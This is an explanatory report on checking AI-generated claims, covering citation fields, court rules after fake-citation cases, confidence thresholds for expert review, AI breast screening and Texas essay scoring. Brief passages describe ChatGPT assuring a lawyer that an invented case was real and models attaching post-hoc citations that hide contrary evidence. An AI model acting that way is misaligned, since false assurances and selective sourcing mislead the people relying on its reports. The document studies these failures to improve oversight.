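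Sources can also make people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing them reduced reliance on incorrect answers. The form should therefore make the source easy to read, ideally by showing the passage next to the claim. This won't catch every error. Beck's reviewers had the source on the same screen and still missed most of the errors that depended on the accounting rules.

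### Fields that the AI fills in itself

An AI system can write a claim first and look for a source afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalisation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can already name the capital of Germany without a document, and cites one because it contains the same answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that about one in seven citations is post-rationalised when models answer questions based on Wikipedia. Training models with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate.

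If the passage supports the claim, it may not matter how the model found it, but a search for agreement can miss evidence on the other side. A model that has already written that a drug is safe will look for a paper that supports this, and the citation field won't show that three others found harm. Ding and colleagues built their chatbot in a similar way. It sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and attached the top results as citations.

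One remedy is to have the system first collect relevant passages, including any that conflict, and then write claims from them. Just asking for sources does less. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), adding "List your Sources." to mental health questions raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9 but barely changed the types of source cited.

The model that wrote a claim is a poor choice for confirming it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that even a model connected to a research database can corrupt citation details as it processes the results, so ordinary software should copy the title, authors and date straight from the database into the form.

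Only a person should complete the "who opened it" field, but requiring a human step doesn't ensure that anyone reads the source. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to try a literature review tool that required their approval at three points before continuing. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. Participants used the tool for only about 15 minutes, and the study did not measure how carefully they reviewed anything.

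### What automated checkers can and cannot detect

Several free tools are good at checking whether a cited case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Anyone can paste a citation into its Citation Lookup page and open the matching case, and developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. The lookup does not check whether the case supports the claim. To check whether a case has been overturned, Hicks still recommends a commercial service while the Free Law Project builds a free one.

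An index can contain a fake. In 2023, an American judge attached an invented case to a ruling against the lawyers who had cited it. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented case's text and added links to the citations in it. According to UNC Law Library, they removed the text within days.

For research papers, free indexes such as PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex serve the same purpose. But a failed lookup is weak evidence of fabrication. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) rechecked an earlier audit, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere, and found that none of the 939 flagged citations was fabricated. Most had been flagged because of software errors, such as identifiers that ran into the next word when the software extracted text from PDF files.

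The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of them combined parts of real publications with invented authors or altered titles, and two included the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. The automated first pass flagged 49 references as suspicious, but only five of these were fabricated, and it missed the other eight. İlter had to examine 326 references individually to find them all. A checker should at least report "not found" separately from "could not check", since an index may be unavailable or may not cover theses and reports.

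AI systems can take on the harder questions, but they raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases. It caught 95.2% of misquotations, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers, the last partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Its overall catch rate was 84.4%, but its F1 score, which combines catching errors and avoiding false alarms, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six flags in ten were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, so an even larger share of flags would be false in a brief with fewer errors.

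### Whether a required field reduces errors

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to work with or without a required citation field and then counted the remaining errors. The case for the field is based on how it works and on tests of its parts.

The closest test comes from satellite engineering. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, had two AI models read test records and fill in a form with 76 fields, such as the vibration limit. The models had to support each value with an exact quotation, which software looked up in the records. Other checks covered units, physical plausibility and whether the two models agreed. Together, the checks stopped all 17 errors, some real and some planted, in values the analysis used. Without the checks, 16 of the 17 would have gone through.

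This is encouraging, but we can't tell how much the quotations contributed, because the system relied first on agreement between the models and turned to the quotation when there was no second model or the two disagreed. The researchers also note that quotations expose invented values but not omissions. A vibration limit is also easier to check than a sentence in a brief, because it is a single number, while the sentence can overstate a ruling in ways that no text search will detect.

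A useful trial would plant unsupported claims in AI drafts and compare three groups of reviewers: one with no citation field, one with a field the AI had filled in, and one that had to open each source and select the passage. It should count both the errors reviewers missed and the correct claims they removed. The second group might do worse than the first, given what Li and Aral found about links and trust.

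Until someone runs that trial, it makes sense to check the most important claims most carefully. MIDAS suggests verifying the 20% to 30% of citations the main argument depends on and spot-checking the others. If each check takes three minutes, reading the passages behind 40 citations takes two hours, and reading the ten most important takes half an hour.

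## Court rules on verifying citations: what the record of fake cases shows

Many courts now make people vouch for the citations in their filings. A false citation can cost the signer money or cause the client to lose the case. Because judges also publish their decisions, courts have the best records of what happens when citation checks become compulsory.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to written rules

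*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury, and his lawyers relied on six cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The court already had the rule it needed for this. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that the court used Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Courts have since written more specific rules anyway.

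Florida adopted its rule because several of its local circuits had begun issuing their own orders on AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced those orders in May with one amendment to Rule 2.515. Signers already vouched that they had read the document and had good grounds for it. They now also represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". They vouch for good grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause has no such limit. If the clause is read literally, even an honest mistake breaches it, although the judge must hear the signer before imposing a penalty and can choose not to impose one.

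The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, published its rule on 20 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the court's *FRAP and Local Rules*. The fullest account of its contents is a Russian legal news report, РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), which says no other federal appeals court has adopted such a rule.

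| | Florida | Tenth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Filings covered | All signed filings, with or without AI | AI-assisted filings |
| What the filer vouches for | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | A person has checked that the sources exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the rulings support the arguments |
| Possible penalties | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs and lawyers' fees | Loss of the affected argument, striking the document, losing the appeal, fines, costs and professional discipline |
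| In force | 15 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both rules also apply to people who represent themselves. The Tenth Circuit's rule more clearly addresses real cases that do not support the argument. In Florida, "accurately cited" might mean only that the case name and page number are correct, though a lawyer who misdescribes a ruling may still lack good grounds for the document.

As published, neither rule requires the filer to quote the supporting passage or record who opened the cited case, so the court gets only a signature.

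### Courts that decided against a rule

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered a similar rule and dropped it in 2024. According to JD Supra, the draft would have made filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed the output. Lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

Lower courts in Florida may no longer impose their own certificate requirements or make filers disclose AI use, because the Florida Supreme Court wanted one statewide standard.

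The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that he justified the new rule by saying the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked properly.

The Tenth Circuit already had strong powers to punish fake citations. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the judges could not find 11 of the cases in Moore's brief, and two real cases did not support the points she cited them for. They ruled against her appeal and, as an alternative ground, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing AI. Two months later, Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reported on lawyer Kusmin Linda Amarsingh, whose fake citations broke the existing ban on frivolous arguments.

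So the new rule adds little to what the court can do after an error. If it prevents errors, it will probably be by telling people exactly what to check when they sign. That could help someone who has no lawyer and has never heard of invented cases. It is less likely to help a lawyer who knows the duty but skips the check because a deadline is near.

The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows the court to treat an argument as waived if nobody verified the AI-drafted text behind it, so a convicted person could lose a good argument because of a lawyer's carelessness. Fining the lawyer instead penalizes the person who could have prevented the error.

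### Why the number of cases is falling

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a database of decisions about AI-invented material in court. A case normally qualifies only if the court has found or implied that a party relied on such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that the database had 2,334 cases in late November. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a 19% drop overall. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, on pace for about 200.

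Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that he also credits greater awareness of the problem. Charlotin offers an automated citation checker, so he has some stake in technical solutions, but there are good reasons to think he is right about the models.

The Florida, Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules came too late to explain a fall that began between the first and second quarters. Florida's rule took effect two weeks before the end of the second quarter, Connecticut's judges issued their requirement in June (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*), and the Tenth Circuit's rule has not taken effect. The rules probably explain little of the fall in the third quarter either, because judges often rule on a brief weeks or months after it arrives.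 Some individual judges and local courts had certification orders earlier, so certification may have contributed something.

Courts have been fining lawyers for citing fake cases since 2023, but the number of incidents has kept growing. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves about 940 cases from all previous years, compared with 1,390 in less than 11 months of 2026. This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, since AI use was growing quickly and there might have been even more cases without them. But the usual penalty is mild. In a January 2026 snapshot of Charlotin's database, 20 of the 50 most recent cases listed only a warning, and another nine listed no outcome.

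The effects of awareness and sanctions are hard to separate, because a lawyer who reads about a colleague's fine learns about both the penalty and the problem. Better models can also help people who have read neither the news nor the court's rules. But models haven't improved steadily. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed more cases than an older model did, so better search tools may matter as much as the models.

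The database could help distinguish these explanations, because it records who filed each document. Lawyers can lose their licences, so if fear of punishment caused most of the fall, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people representing themselves. If better models caused it, both groups should have improved, although lawyers may use different tools.

### What the count leaves out

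We can't turn the count into a rate because we don't know how many filings used AI or how many citations they contained. If AI-assisted filings grew by half while cases fell by 19%, the rate per filing would have fallen by 46%. But if judges became less interested in writing about fake citations, the rate might not have fallen at all.

The most recent figures are also incomplete. The January snapshot had 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 were from before 2026. The November figures imply about 944 from before 2026, so at least 80 older cases were added after the snapshot, an increase of nearly a tenth. If the third-quarter figure grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 410, still below the first two quarters. Recorded cases therefore probably did fall up to September, but the fourth-quarter figure of 117 could rise a lot.

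Detection is also uneven. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Even there, judges miss errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checker found at least two examples and several misdescribed sources. Better checking by judges or opponents would raise the number of recorded cases even if briefs were becoming more accurate.

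*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in late October, up from the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. The entries include suspected and disputed cases. This growth doesn't contradict the fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures, because a running total can only rise. But the latest update added 13 decisions, so the problem has not gone away in Britain.

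Lee provisionally classes 64% of the entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. In the January snapshot of Charlotin's database, a smaller share, 28 of the 50 most recent cases, involved people without a lawyer. Rules aimed only at lawyers would therefore miss a large part of the problem. These figures don't show which group makes errors more often, because nobody knows how many documents each group filed with AI.

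### Where the checks broke down

In *Mata*, the lawyer asked the system that had invented the case whether the case was real. Several later cases involved a better check, or at least a plan for one, but fake citations still ended up in the filings.

*Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, shows why lawyers have to check citations after the last edit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) asked the defence lawyer Christopher Kachouroff how AI had been used in a motion. Kachouroff said he had drafted it himself, "and then we ran it through AI". He had not checked the citations after that. An AI system that rewrites a draft can add or change citations, even if the lawyer wrote the draft from real cases.

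The defence lawyers said they had filed the wrong draft by mistake. The judge was sceptical, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in its list of court orders, and fined two of them $3,000 each. In *JMOR Properties*, too, a corrected draft never reached the court. A firm could prevent staff from filing an uncorrected draft with software that locks the checked version, allows only that file to go to the court, and requires a new check after any change.

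A correction can also introduce new errors. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a Nevada case in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases. Their corrected brief contained more of them. When a brief is found to cite an invented case, it makes sense to recheck every citation in the corrected version, preferably using someone who did not prepare the first one.

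This matters for courts that let parties replace a faulty filing, such as the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, which strikes a filing with AI errors and gives the party 14 days to submit a new one. That is fairer than dismissing the case when someone made an honest mistake, but it protects the court only if someone checks the new version properly.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow had an AI policy and had warned its lawyers about invented citations. One of its partners nevertheless used ChatGPT to add citations to motions that a colleague had drafted, and nobody verified them before filing. The judge reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not penalise the firm. The policy relied on lawyers to follow it, and nothing prevented them from filing a document with unchecked citations.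 The partner's seniority may have made things worse, because junior staff are unlikely to question a partner's additions.

Sometimes the person responsible for checking a document gets it too late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. A second signer can't catch errors without time to read the document, so a firm needs an internal deadline well before the court's.

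Delegating the check to a paralegal may not be enough either. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) puts the duty on the lawyer. For a court filing, the paralegal in the earlier example could still open the cases and reject obvious errors, but a lawyer would have to read the remaining passages.

AI errors can enter a filing without anyone thinking of the work as AI-assisted. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". A Guardian report, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), traced the reference to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted documents depends on the filer noticing that AI was involved. Florida's rule does not, because it covers every citation.

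Even a reputable database can be wrong. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was inadvertent. Looking the case up in a different database, or opening the decision itself, would have been a better check than relying on one publisher.

### Real cases, wrongly described

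Robert links to a November 2026 Texas Lawyer article under a headline saying that fake citations are falling and subtler errors may be replacing them. These errors include altered quotations, citations of overturned rulings and real cases that do not support the argument.

In the January snapshot, 47 of the 50 recorded cases still involved something invented, usually a case, and 17 involved a misdescribed source, often in the same filing. One of the three without an invention was *Tolbert v. State*, in which a Georgia lawyer's errors included false quotations, a misdescribed case and one that had been overturned. The court ordered the lawyer to send its opinion to the client and the state bar. A similar breakdown of the latest cases would show how far the mix has shifted.

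Misdescribed cases could make up a much larger share of bad citations even if lawyers misdescribe no more cases than before. Suppose that 100 bad citations include 60 invented cases and 40 misdescribed ones. If a simple lookup removes 54 of the invented cases and none of the others, the misdescribed share rises from 40% to 87% (40 of the remaining 46).

They are probably also undercounted, because the judge or the opposing side has to read the case to notice the error, and many opponents have no lawyer. Lawyers overstated rulings long before ChatGPT existed, so a court that does notice the error may not connect it with AI.

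Requiring a promise that the cited authorities exist was a sensible response to *Mata*, but free software can now check that for a whole brief. The Tenth Circuit's requirement that someone confirm the rulings support the arguments is now more useful, but much harder to enforce.

### How to test whether a rule works

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) has required every filing before Judge Nina Wang since December 2025 to include a certificate about AI use, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. Other judges in the same court have different requirements. Federal trial courts usually assign civil cases to judges at random, so similar cases end up under different rules.

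Wang also presided over *Coomer v. Lindell*, and lawyers may be more careful before a judge who has fined people for fake citations. Researchers should therefore compare the change in Wang's cases after December 2025 with the change in the other judges' cases over the same period. Suppose filings that cite an invented case fell from 10 to 4 per 1,000 for Wang and from 10 to 7 for the other judges. Better models and general awareness would account for the fall of 3 that both groups share, and the certificate might account for the further fall of 3 in Wang's cases.

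Florida allows another comparison because, on 15 June 2026, circuits with no AI order gained a citation rule, while circuits that already had an order mostly replaced one promise of accuracy with another. If promising accuracy makes people check, the first months should show a larger improvement in the circuits that had no earlier order. *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (Focal News, 2026) describes new rules in two Oklahoma counties, and researchers could compare those counties with neighbouring ones that have no such rules. Comparisons between states are weaker because their rules, lawyers and caseloads differ. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) describes a New York rule that requires filers to understand AI's limitations as well as to avoid fictitious authorities.

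Researchers would have to draw filings at random from each group and check the citations themselves, because a new rule may prompt judges to look harder and so report more errors. They would also have to count lawyers and self-represented people separately. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, they would need about 4,700 filings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halved the rate. Software could do most of the checking for invented cases. Finding misdescribed cases would require human readers, but the sample could be smaller because these errors are probably more common. If one citation in ten was misdescribed, about 430 citations per group, each from a different filing, would be enough to detect a halving.

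## When to escalate: uncertainty signals and thresholds

Few organisations can have an expert check every AI-generated claim, so they need triggers, which are conditions for moving a case out of the normal process and sending it to an expert. Some triggers are fixed rules about the type of case. Others escalate a case when the AI system's estimated chance of being wrong crosses a threshold.

### Fixed rules

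A fixed rule depends on what the claim is about and how much harm an error could do. A clinic might escalate every draft that changes the dose of a blood thinner, an agency every payment above $10,000, and a law firm every claim marked "no source found". Actions such as surgery or the permanent deletion of a record deserve their own rule because nobody can undo them.

Software can apply most of these rules without judging whether the claim is right, so they catch errors stated confidently as readily as those stated hesitantly. But the rules are imprecise, so a $10,000 limit sends many routine payments to a senior officer and lets a wrong payment of $9,900 through. Staff who find the extra step annoying can also avoid it by splitting a payment in two.

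### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and an error that gets out costs *L* on average. Releasing the claim without review has an expected cost of *p·L*. If an expert with catch rate *d* reviews it first at a cost of *c*, the expected cost is *c* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L*, because the expert misses some errors. The review is the cheaper option when:

p·d·L > c

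The threshold for *p* is therefore *c*/(*d·L*). If an error costs $2,000, a review costs $40 and the expert catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 40/(0.8 × 2,000), or 2.5%.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, or 5%. If nothing indicates which claims are more likely to be wrong, the expert should review them all. This costs $40,000 and catches 40 errors that would have cost $80,000. The better model makes only 5 errors, so the same $40,000 review catches 4 errors that would have cost $8,000. Reviewing that model's work saves money only if something picks out the doubtful claims.

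The formula also supports fixed rules for the most serious cases. If an error would cost $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%, or one claim in 4,000. Very few organisations have the records to show that a type of claim is wrong less often than that, so it is simpler to review every claim in these cases.

Experts can also change correct claims by mistake. If they do this to 1% of correct claims, and each mistake also costs $2,000, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%. The formula assumes that someone acts on the expert's findings, but Penda's officers often failed to act on red alerts.

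### Stated confidence

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

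Which property matters more depends on how the organisation uses the number. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge signals for routing cases to people by how well the signals rank cases. A good ranking is enough if experts have a fixed number of hours and start with the most doubtful claims, but applying the cost formula requires *p* itself.

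A model can rank cases fairly well while being badly calibrated, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and estimate its chance on each. The main analysis covered 87 problems. The estimates implied that the model would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9:

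| Estimated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

When one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.

These were forecasts about research problems, so the same degree of overconfidence may not apply to a clinic note. But a table like this can be used to correct a badly calibrated model, by replacing its stated figure with the success rate of past cases in the same band. Here, an estimate of 80–89% would become 37.5%, although eight problems are far too few to rely on.

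On questions with known answers, the best models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly all its answers.

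The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. Its actual score was better, at 0.103, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 despite being right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% throughout would have given the volunteer 0.208, so this person was apparently better than Gemini at recognising their own guesses.

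Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A single confidence threshold would therefore send experts too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, this raised their confidence from near zero to as high as 60%. It may therefore help to ask for a confidence rating in a new query that presents the answer as someone else's work.

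### Disagreement between answers

Another signal comes from asking the model the same question several times. If ten attempts all give the same dose, that dose is more likely to be right than if the attempts give four different doses. Before comparing the answers, the software has to group those that mean the same thing, such as "twice daily" and "every 12 hours".

Escalating when a model's repeated answers disagree works poorly for questions with several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. On questions with one right answer, the model was right 48.0% of the time and its average confidence, based on how well its answers agreed in meaning, was 60.8%. On questions with six right answers, its accuracy rose to 61.7% but its confidence fell to 45.2%, presumably because it gave different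 right answers on different attempts. A threshold based on agreement would have escalated more of the six-answer questions, even though the model handled them better. The method therefore suits doses, dates and amounts payable better than advice on how to word a contract. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

Comparing different models can expose some of those repeated errors, though not the ones the models share. In Kohli's test of nine models, the majority answer was wrong on about 37% of the disputed items and 9% of the unanimous ones. The disputed items contained about 90% of the errors, but they also made up two-thirds of the test.

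### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Statistical methods can use any of these signals to set a limit on the error rate. Suppose a firm wants to release claims above a certain confidence level without review, as long as fewer than 2.5% are wrong. It chooses the level, draws a random sample of 119 claims above it and has experts check them thoroughly. If the experts find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%, because a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 2.5% or higher (0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.049).

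A related method, conformal prediction, keeps a set of possible answers instead of one. A hospital could take 99 past cases with known diagnoses and record the score the model gave the correct diagnosis in each. It then finds the tenth-lowest of those scores and, in each new case, keeps every diagnosis that scores at least that high. The set will include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If it contains more than one diagnosis, the case goes to a specialist.

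The 90% is an average over all cases, so accuracy could be lower among those with a single remaining diagnosis. Because those cases skip the specialist, the hospital would have to check a sample of them separately.

Both methods also assume that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. A model update or a new group of patients can break that assumption without visible sign, so the organisation needs to repeat the test after such changes.

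### Errors made with high confidence

Suppose confidence scores divide the original 1,000 claims into 200 low-confidence claims and 800 high-confidence claims. The low-confidence group contains 40 of the 50 errors, an error rate of 20%, and the high-confidence group contains the other 10, a rate of 1.25%. With a threshold of 2.5%, only the low-confidence claims go to the expert.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors released | Loss from errors | Total cost |
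|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 50 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Review all 1,000 claims | $40,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Review the 200 doubtful claims | $8,000 | 18 | $36,000 | $44,000 |

Reviewing only the doubtful claims costs the least overall, but it releases 18 errors instead of 10. The expert misses 8 of them and never sees the other 10, so even a perfect expert could catch at most 40 of the 50 errors.

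The threshold for review falls as errors cost more. At $4,000 per error, it is 1.25%, which is the error rate in the confident group. Above that cost, the expert should review everything.

The expert should also check a random sample of the confident claims, as with answers that several models agree on. At this error rate, a sample of 100 claims would contain about one error on average.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

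The strongest evidence for escalating by estimated risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The study counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The figures for cancers found come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the workload figure comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast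 cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. The rate was 12% lower, but that difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The drop in workload implies that only about one mammogram in eight had two readers.

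AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and detecting those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but interval cancers are a better measure of what the screening missed.

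The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the images. The marks could have helped radiologists find more cancers even if every mammogram had still had two readers.

Risk scores can miss the same cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied two versions of the software, including the one used in MASAI, to Norwegian mammograms. The MASAI version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no threshold could have caught them all. But the figures support having one radiologist read low-scoring mammograms, as in MASAI, instead of relying on the software alone.

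### Automated essay scoring in Texas

Texas uses both kinds of trigger in scoring its STAAR school tests. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored most written answers. It learns from answers people have already scored to predict the score a person would give, and is not a chatbot. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

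Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from reading and writing tests. The engine scored all of them, and people then scored 28.2% again:

| Reason for human scoring | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Fixed rule, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual score | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% |

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final. The confidence estimate comes from a separate statistical model that predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), low confidence often means an answer is on the border between two scores.

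On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% of the time in the low-confidence group, so the signal does find more doubtful answers. But these rates imply that the low-confidence group, about a sixth of short answers, contained only a little over a third of the disagreements. Most of the others were on answers that the engine had scored with more confidence.

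People also found the low-confidence answers harder to score. Two human scorers agreed on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% of the short answers in the random sample. In the cost formula, the expert's catch rate may therefore fall as the probability of error rises.

Each of the two versions of the engine Texas used that spring flagged roughly the 10% of answers for which its confidence was lowest. This threshold makes staffing predictable, but it isn't based on the harm errors would do. It sends about the same number of answers to people however well the engine performs, and it doesn't account for a mistake mattering more to a student who is one point short of passing.

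Some fixed rules were more useful than others. Expert scorers read about 65,000 answers that the final version of the engine flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary and gave nearly all of them zero, so the agency is considering dropping that trigger. The experts gave a wide range of marks to essays flagged for unusual scores, which suggests those essays did need human review.

Under other rules, the engine automatically gives an essay a zero, for example if it has eight words or fewer or is mostly copied from the test. About 10% of essays received such a zero, and none of the three routes sends them to a human scorer. If one of these rules wrongly gives an essay a zero, the random check won't reveal it.

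### The disputes over Texas scores

Parents and school districts can also ask for a person to rescore an answer. This costs $50 unless the score changes, and scores can't go down (The Dallas Morning News, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). Requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about a fifth of those submitted.

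This doesn't show that the engine is worse than people. The engine had given the original score in 58% of the successful requests and human scorers in the other 42%, although people score only about a quarter of answers. That comparison is unfair to the human scorers because they get the borderline answers, where a second reader is more likely to disagree. Districts also choose which tests to submit, and because scores can't fall, the results include only the disagreements that favour the student.

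The state's defence has a similar weakness. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading answers. Most answers were never rescored, so this is not an error rate. The state also argues that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

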